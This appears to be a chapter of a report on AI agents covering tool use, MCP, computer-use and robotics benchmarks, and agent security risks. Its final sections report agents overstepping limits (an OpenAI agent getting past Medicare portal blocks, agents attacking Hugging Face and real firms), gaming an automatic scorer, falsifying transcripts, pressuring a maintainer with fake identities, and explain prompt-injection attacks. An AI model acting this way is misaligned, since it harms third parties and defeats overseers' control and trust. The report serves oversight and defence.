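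Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal argument that such gains go beyond convenience. Suppose a correct solution has to contain the output of an ideal hash function, whose m bits look random to anyone who can't run it. A model with access to the function gets the bits from one call. Without access it has to guess them, so its probability of producing the same solution is

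P_text = P_tool · 2^(−m).

For m = 256, the length of a common kind of hash, the factor is about 10^−77. No realistic number of attempts would produce the solution, so RL can't reinforce it.

The proof assumes an ideal hash function for convenience, but real hash functions are fixed procedures that a model could in principle work through token by token. Lin and Xu's other argument, about length, is more relevant to ordinary work. A loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, but at least ten million if the model has to write out each test. For any token limit, problems above a certain size fit only as programs, and a longer context only raises that size.

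Lin and Xu also compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without Python on 512 very hard competition problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. The version with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the other did not, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the other solved. The version with Python had also gone through RL, so the gain isn't due to the tool alone. But text-only RL tends to add little when a model gets hundreds of attempts, so the training probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

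The version with Python also did better on problems that relied more on mathematical insight than on heavy computation, solving about nine percentage points more of them. It often used code to test a guess on a few cases, then tried another approach if the guess failed.

In theory, a model with tools can do everything it could do without them, because it can ignore them. Lin and Xu's theorem is about which solutions a model can produce. Having more solutions available doesn't mean the model will find the right one more often, so the drop in Qwen3-30B-Thinking's score is consistent with the theorem.

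More tool calls don't guarantee better answers. Lin and Xu changed the training so that the model ran code earlier, and the average number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition stayed about the same. An earlier version of this change, which added a reward bonus for early calls, made training unstable. When all of the model's attempts at a problem were correct, their rewards differed only in the bonus, so training penalised about half of the correct solutions for running code too late.

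Running code can also confirm a mistake. In one counting problem that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues describe, the untrained Qwen3 model calculated 2420 / 32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then checked its work with a program based on the same wrong assumption. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. The trained model found the correct answer, 88, by running code throughout its reasoning and using each result in the next step.

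### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, each AI application needs a separate connector for every outside service it uses, so linking ten applications to 200 services could require 2,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and service implements the standard once, for a total of 210 implementations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares MCP, the most widely used standard of this kind, to a universal plug.

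An MCP server is a small program that gives agents access to resources such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. When an application connects, the server sends a list of its tools with their descriptions and inputs, and the harness can put this list straight into the model's context. Servers can also supply documents and ready-made prompts. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and handed it over to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, so the protocol's development no longer formally depends on one AI company.

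Developers publish many of these servers openly, so researchers can see what they are building for agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) found 73,338 possible servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. After he removed duplicates, servers without any stars, and entries that were not working servers with clearly defined tools, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by what they do, and 14 experts who each checked 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein also had download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

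| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | search the web, read a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | plan a task, analyse data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | edit a file, send an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read information, but people mostly download tools that change something. These action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so agents were still mainly a technology for programmers. Payments were a small but fast-growing exception, with the number of servers that could make them rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

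The download figures are only a rough guide to use, because someone can install a server without an agent ever calling it. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular browser server with many action tools can shift the totals a good deal. The figures leave out the built-in connections in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The move towards action is probably real, because companies were also launching coding and browsing agents at the time, but its exact size is uncertain.

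The tools on public servers can be an early sign of what ordinary users will get. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same that August.

### How much the harness adds

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra follow the same pattern as those for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one fitted to the provider's interface. That 37.2-point gain is larger than the 7.6 points by which GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its score in the standard harness.

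However, a harness may provide most of its improvement at once. Both models score at or near 100% in the fitted harness, which leaves little or no room for further engineering to raise their scores on this test. A good harness also helps unusually well on ARC-AGI-3, because a player has to remember what earlier moves revealed about the rules. The gain would probably be smaller on a task where all the relevant information fits on one page.

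*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separately tested one harness decision, whether to keep a model's reasoning after each tool call. Some systems discard it and keep only the results. When the reasoning was kept, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. That is little more than one of the competition's 30 problems, but the change helped on all seven tests. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to work out its plan again from the tool's output.

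### Compounding errors and recovery

Agents often need dozens or hundreds of tool calls to finish a task, so small error rates matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, it would complete a 100-step task, such as a proof, only about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model completes with a given success rate s:

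H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, this gives task lengths of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point makes the possible task ten times as long. METR's time horizons could therefore keep doubling even if scores on short tests hardly changed.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself. Suppose instead that it notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error becomes

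(1 − 0.01 · (1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

For a model, repairing nine out of ten mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many. But the model has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and some are much easier to notice than others. A program that crashes produces an error message, while one that runs on a wrong assumption looks normal. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

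Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts, and most of the models made almost no errors in the first turn. But the success rate of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

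To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so after many mistakes, another mistake is a plausible continuation. Larger models were no less prone to this.

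Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. In a version of the test with many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed within four. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, 2,100 steps at a 50% success rate would imply an accuracy of about 99.97% per step. The models date from 2025, and the task was artificial and could be done perfectly by a one-line program, but the result suggests that compounding errors are a much smaller barrier than they seemed before reasoning models.

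Developers can also train models directly to recover from failed tool calls. He and colleagues created training examples in which they made some of the calls fail, either by damaging the code so that it crashed or by leaving it intact and returning a false error such as a timeout. Each example then continued with a repair. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, and then with RL, improved from 3.2% to 40.4% on AIME 2024. The training also taught the model to think at length between calls, so the gain can't be attributed to the deliberate failures alone.

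*PruneTIR* (2026) instead prunes tool calls while the model is working, to reduce the harm from failed ones. The method needs no further training and fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a record of errors leads to more errors. Deleting every failure would go too far, though, because without a record of what it has tried, a model may try it again.

### Larger tool sets, longer memory and several agents

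The number of public MCP tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. At 100 tokens each, their descriptions would take up nearly 18 million tokens, more than any model could read. A harness with many tools therefore has to search for the relevant ones before the model can choose between them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that MCP tools made most models more accurate on ordinary computer tasks and reduced the number of steps. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly worse without a search step to narrow down the tools.

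Agents increasingly write tools as well as use them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. An agent that can write a reliable tool whenever it needs one would depend less on public collections of tools. Stein points out that his way of monitoring agents would then stop working.

Longer memory would let an agent reuse what it learned in earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues describe agents that record their failed attempts and consult those records later, and others that are trained with reinforcement learning to decide what to store and retrieve. This should reduce repeated work, but a wrong conclusion saved in permanent memory could lead to mistakes in every later task that relies on it, not only in the task where it arose.

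Developers also divide work between several agents, for example a manager that assigns tasks, workers that carry them out and a critic that checks the results. Anthropic's demonstration with more than 1,000 subagents was an extreme case. Whether a critic justifies the extra computation depends on how many mistakes it catches that the workers miss. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its mistakes. It then has an 82% chance of completing 100 steps successfully. A critic that catches half of the remaining mistakes raises this to 90%, but if the critic is a copy of the same model and overlooks the same things, the chance stays close to 82%.

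Training a team of agents is harder than training one agent because a single reward at the end gives little indication of which agent, or which of its calls, led to the result. Hu and colleagues consider this problem unsolved even for one agent that makes a long series of calls. A method from He and colleagues avoids it by scoring each call against one from a worked example, but developers won't have a worked example for tasks that no one has done before.

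## Models that operate computers and robots

Much of the software people use at work has no tools that an agent can call, so developers also train models to operate it as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. As of late 2026, the best models do this nearly as well as people on tasks that take a few minutes, but they fully complete fewer than half of the tasks in a test where most take people over an hour. Models now write control software for robots very quickly, but there is still little evidence that robots can do physical work reliably in unfamiliar places.

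### From screenshot to click

Computer use follows the same loop as other tool calls. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a screenshot, and the model generates an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates, a few typed characters or a scroll. The harness carries out the action, waits for the screen to update and takes another screenshot. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is finished or impossible, or when the loop reaches a limit on steps or time.

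Many programs provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons and fields that screen readers use. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. They relied on screenshots because every platform has them, whereas accessibility data can be incomplete or missing. Their harness translates the model's "click" into the equivalent action on each system, such as a tap on an Android phone.

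A model that works from pictures of the screen can choose the right button and still miss it by a few pixels, a problem that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes in an early smartphone agent. Newer models miss less often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a given element in a screenshot, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

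### One expense claim in six steps

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, includes a task that requires the agent to file a travel expense claim on a company's old web portal. Simplified, the task has six steps.

The agent starts by reading the company's guide, which lists the account codes and the documents to attach. It will need these rules again much later, and agents often lose such constraints before then. Next it searches the user's email for receipts and matches them with charges in a bank account. Then it fills in the form. If it clicks slightly too low in a menu, it may select the neighbouring account code, and the page will still look normal.

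While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. An agent that has finished with the inbox may never check it again. In a similar purchasing task, a chat message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rule. The fifth step is to fill in missing information. The agent can find the employee's details in a previous claim, but it can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user, and agents often guess instead.

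Finally, the agent should check the claim and submit it. In the benchmark's runs, agents read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted claims that could still have wrong fields or missing documents. An agent that treats the portal's confirmation page as proof of success will tell its user the job is done, and the user may not learn otherwise until the finance department rejects the claim.

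Some failures come from the loop itself. On a hotel booking site in the same benchmark, an advertisement moves around the page. The model correctly finds its close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the harness clicks. People hardly notice this problem because they watch the screen continuously.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures on its long tasks to lost information and missing checks rather than to poor mouse control. The models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still found that click mistakes and irrelevant actions were important causes of failure. These findings are compatible, since more accurate clicking helps an agent reach the later steps but does not help it notice that an email has changed the task.

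### Using the screen or calling the program directly

If a program has an interface for other software, one call can replace dozens of clicks and save a lot of time. The *OSWorld 2.0* harness pauses for three seconds after every action, so when Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 single actions per task, the pauses alone came to about 16 minutes. Agents can save some time by requesting several actions after one screenshot, but they then act without seeing the result of each click. This reduced the average number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.8 from 190 to 103.

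Direct access can also use fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, program interfaces and files, and generated about 37,000 tokens per task. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between code and the screen. It generated about 150,000 tokens per task but completed 18% of tasks, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals.

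According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the 676 tasks in a Mac benchmark at the first try when it had a command line, scripts and a library of ready-made recipes for common chores. With only the screen, mouse and keyboard, it solved 39.2%. The better-equipped agent had an advantage only on tasks that matched a recipe, where it solved 89.4% against 55.9%. Companies will therefore probably automate their most frequent tasks through direct calls and use screen control for old, rare or closed programs, where its wider reach justifies the extra time.

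The same Mac tests also measured consistency by giving systems four attempts at each task. The best system solved 85.2% of tasks at least once but only 58.6% every time. If it had been 73.7% likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved only about 30% all four times. So it could do more than half of the tasks dependably, about a quarter only sometimes, and about 15% not at all. GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks split in a similar way.

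### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

The first OSWorld, from 2024, consists of short tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. *OSWorld* reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks at its launch, while the best model completed 12.24%. Intelligence Indeed (2026), a Chinese automation company, says the first result above the human level came at the end of 2025 and reports 90.2% for its own agent in July 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, confirms that figure and lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using the screen alone.

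Researchers can learn little more from this test. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks and warns that differences between scores may reflect skill at using the terminal and Python rather than the graphical interface.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as before. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, of which there are 27 on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. Assuming full credit for the completed tasks, it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish:

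(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43.

An expense claim that is 43% correct is of little use. The runs cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per completed task, and someone would still have to check which tasks were complete.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of a later release that works without internet access. The score is more than three times the June result, but the two are not directly comparable. On the same subset, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, so Astra led its best rival by 2.4 points. Its speed improved more clearly, to an estimated 40 minutes per task from Sol's 75.

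The table gives the main results. The figures for Opus 5 come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of late November. The result for Fable 5.1 comes from Steel.dev, which tracks published scores.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | benchmark team's run, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | best entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
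| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | another entry there, same effort setting |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline subset of August release |

The highest rate of full completion is 44.3%, but Snorkel AI does not explain why the same model has a second entry 13 points lower. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 5, which the software company Vellum reproduces, is 39.6%. All three figures are well above the June record. The leaderboard had no entries for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may do better. Models on the leaderboard with partial scores close to Astra's fully complete roughly 30% to 40% of tasks, which is a more realistic guess at how often Astra finishes such work.

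Length is only part of the difficulty. In the June tests, none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work at a screen.

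Models' skill also varies between operating systems. In Shen and colleagues' tests from November 2026, tasks took people an average of 67 actions and a little over three minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 68.5% of tasks overall and people at 77.3%. All three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best model results were 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS, 26 and 34 points behind people. Phones may be harder partly because they have picker wheels and on-screen keyboards that desktop programs lack. Models may also have had less practice on macOS and iOS, which require Apple hardware, while developers can run thousands of copies of Linux cheaply. If so, the gap should narrow once companies pay for the training.

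### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action (VLA) model applies the same loop to a robot. It takes in camera images, an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and produces movements instead of clicks. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as tokens. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and generated a step number for each part of the command: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper opens. If a single command can move the hand by up to 5 cm in either direction, one step is about 0.4 mm.

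Large models are too slow to generate every command this way when a robot needs dozens a second. Many newer designs therefore add a smaller network that turns the large model's internal state into a short sequence of smooth movements. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and repeats the process.

Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The model can learn what a sleeve looks like from the web data, but it has to learn from the recordings how to straighten one. The recordings are expensive to make, and there is no equivalent of the web to collect them from, which is one reason robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

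### A robot dog and a beach ball

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot by writing programs for it. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, one with access to Claude, and asked both to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long. The model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the work alone.

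Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the trial with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model had to connect to the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a steering program, track the robot's path and detect the ball. On the four tasks both human teams had finished, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It completed all five tasks in about 12 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude.

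The model then failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, though people using a hand controller succeeded after some practice by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so with more time and better supporting software.

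The trial is good evidence that models have become much faster at setting up unfamiliar hardware, which mainly involves reading documentation and writing code, though an expert would have been a tougher comparison than two small teams of beginners. The trial is much weaker evidence about physical skill, because the robot could already walk and the model never had to control its legs. The setting was also simple, with one kind of robot, one ball and staff standing by, whereas a robot that works in people's homes has to cope with stairs, pets and objects it has never seen.

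The robotics start-up Sunday claims progress on that harder problem. According to Clark in *Import AI 466*, the company first trains its model, ACT-2, on a broad range of data, then improves it with a small amount of practice on Sunday's own robots. Sunday says the gains in reliability carry over to real homes the model has not seen. It reports 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, a success rate of 99.1%, which implies about seven failures. At that rate, a household that washes 30 garments a week would have about one failed fold a month.

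That would be good enough for laundry, but the figure comes from the company, and Clark doesn't say how many of the folds took place in unfamiliar homes. Folding mistakes are also easy to correct, since the robot can shake out a shirt and start again, whereas a dropped glass may break. Sunday planned to place its robots with families in autumn 2026. Failure rates from those homes, over months and across many chores, would be much stronger evidence than a count of folds.

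## How tool access changes the risks

Tool access adds three risks. Outsiders can plant instructions in what an agent reads (prompt injection), people can use agents to attack others, and an agent can exceed its authority without anyone asking it to. Misuse and overreach both led to breaches in 2026. Prompt injection remains unsolved, and the most dependable defences against it make agents less useful.

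### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection works because the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the agent opens all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Other software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can take a customer's name through a separate channel, so that nothing typed into the name field runs as a command. A harness can label a passage as untrusted, but the label is only more tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow its user than a web page, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Instructions in images and sound can exploit the same weakness.

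Suppose a small accountancy firm has an agent that can read client files, open invoices that arrive by email and send replies. One invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to send a client's tax returns to a stranger. Security researchers call this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The theft requires all three, because the stranger needs something to steal, a way to instruct the agent and a way to receive the data. Email isn't the only way out, because opening a web address also sends data to whoever runs the site. Removing every way out would prevent the theft, but a hidden instruction could still tell the agent to delete the files.

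Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows that the success of such attacks depends heavily on the setting. In a coding environment, none succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen, using extended reasoning but no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at 17.8% each would have succeeded in practically every one, so the model must have been very robust in some and weak in others. Opus 4.6 is ten months old, and its successors may be more resistant, but an attacker who can plant an attack on thousands of pages gets many attempts.

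Attackers have already begun to target the software around agents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 that exploited configuration files for coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages with over 518 million combined downloads. The second led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. The malware also exploited ordinary development infrastructure, so these totals don't show how much damage came through AI tools.

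### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit what the agent may do. If the accountancy firm's agent can't send anything, instructions in an invoice can't make it leak the tax returns, but it also can't answer the client.

Another defence uses two models to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. One plans the work and never sees the invoices. The other reads them but can't call tools, and passes back only values such as an amount or a date. The harness records where each value came from and can block private data from going to an address taken from an invoice. CaMeL, a system of this kind that Google researchers built in 2025, completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The drop is probably larger for jobs the agent can't plan before reading the document, such as "do what the client asks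 in this email".

A harness can also require the user to confirm actions. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task, so approving all of them at five seconds each would take about 26 minutes. Requiring confirmation only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders is more practical, but users who have approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

Telling the model to be careful takes almost no effort, but it is a much weaker safeguard. The security organisation OWASP reviewed incidents from the third quarter of 2026 and concluded that restrictions in the prompt alone can't reliably contain an agent, according to SC Media's summary. OWASP recommends network isolation, monitoring and credentials that give access only to what the task requires.

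### Agents in the hands of attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models can carry an attack on their own in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Attacking the company network in one range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

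If every step were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to 99% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from 30% to 72%. The range had no defenders, though, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score doesn't mean a model could take over a well-protected company.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each operation. Outsiders can't verify this estimate, but if it is right, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's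 output sometimes overstated its findings or included credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check it.

A year later such attacks look more common. According to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Many exploited familiar weaknesses, but attackers could now do so faster, more persistently and more cheaply. Microsoft described an agent that went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a store of digital secrets in five minutes. Amazon reported a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some long attempts failed and one exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

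*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an alleged breach in which an agent logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026).

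These cases are stronger evidence of cheaper attacks than of more sophisticated ones. Cheaper attacks matter most to small organisations that previously weren't worth a criminal's time, such as a dental practice with an old server. AI companies can block customers who misuse their models, but they can't block someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it privately.

### Four cases from the summer of 2026

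In the cases that alarmed governments most, nobody had asked the agents to attack the organisations they broke into. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way in and retrieved aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

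OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, when it emailed a government address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

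The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with its usual cyber safeguards turned off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to a group of connected servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

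Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the group information. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on reading transcripts afterwards. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so details may change.

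OpenAI had received warnings. In May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents in an evaluation of the same kind compromised an internal server. The next day, an alert led staff to such an evaluation, but those on call advised that it could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the server stop working. OpenAI took it offline and made some changes, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the breach.

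OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company.

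Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs involved, it noted in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

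Between 25 and 28 July, agents also acted against real people and organisations during an AISI test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI systems, a form of prompt injection. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

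The table shows how long it took to discover each case and notify those affected.

| Case | Activity | Discovery | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | from April | 24 July | 27 July |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | before publication |

Only AISI noticed the activity while its test was still running, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusions.

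More cases have emerged since. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and that Google and Meta acknowledged breaches during their own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though a number that large may include many trivial ones.

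### Badly run tests or a growing tendency

One explanation is that companies removed the safeguards from capable agents, gave them hacking tasks and left them connected to the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that AISI's agents attacked real targets under those conditions. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

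This accounts for much of what happened in the cyber tests, where attacking was the assignment. It doesn't fit the Medicare case, in which the assignment was ordinary research and a website refused the agent's requests. It also doesn't explain why some agents continued once they had evidence that they should stop. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task. In the AISI test, some prompts wrongly suggested that there was no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic later examined the case and found Mythos 5 very difficult to divert from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

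CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

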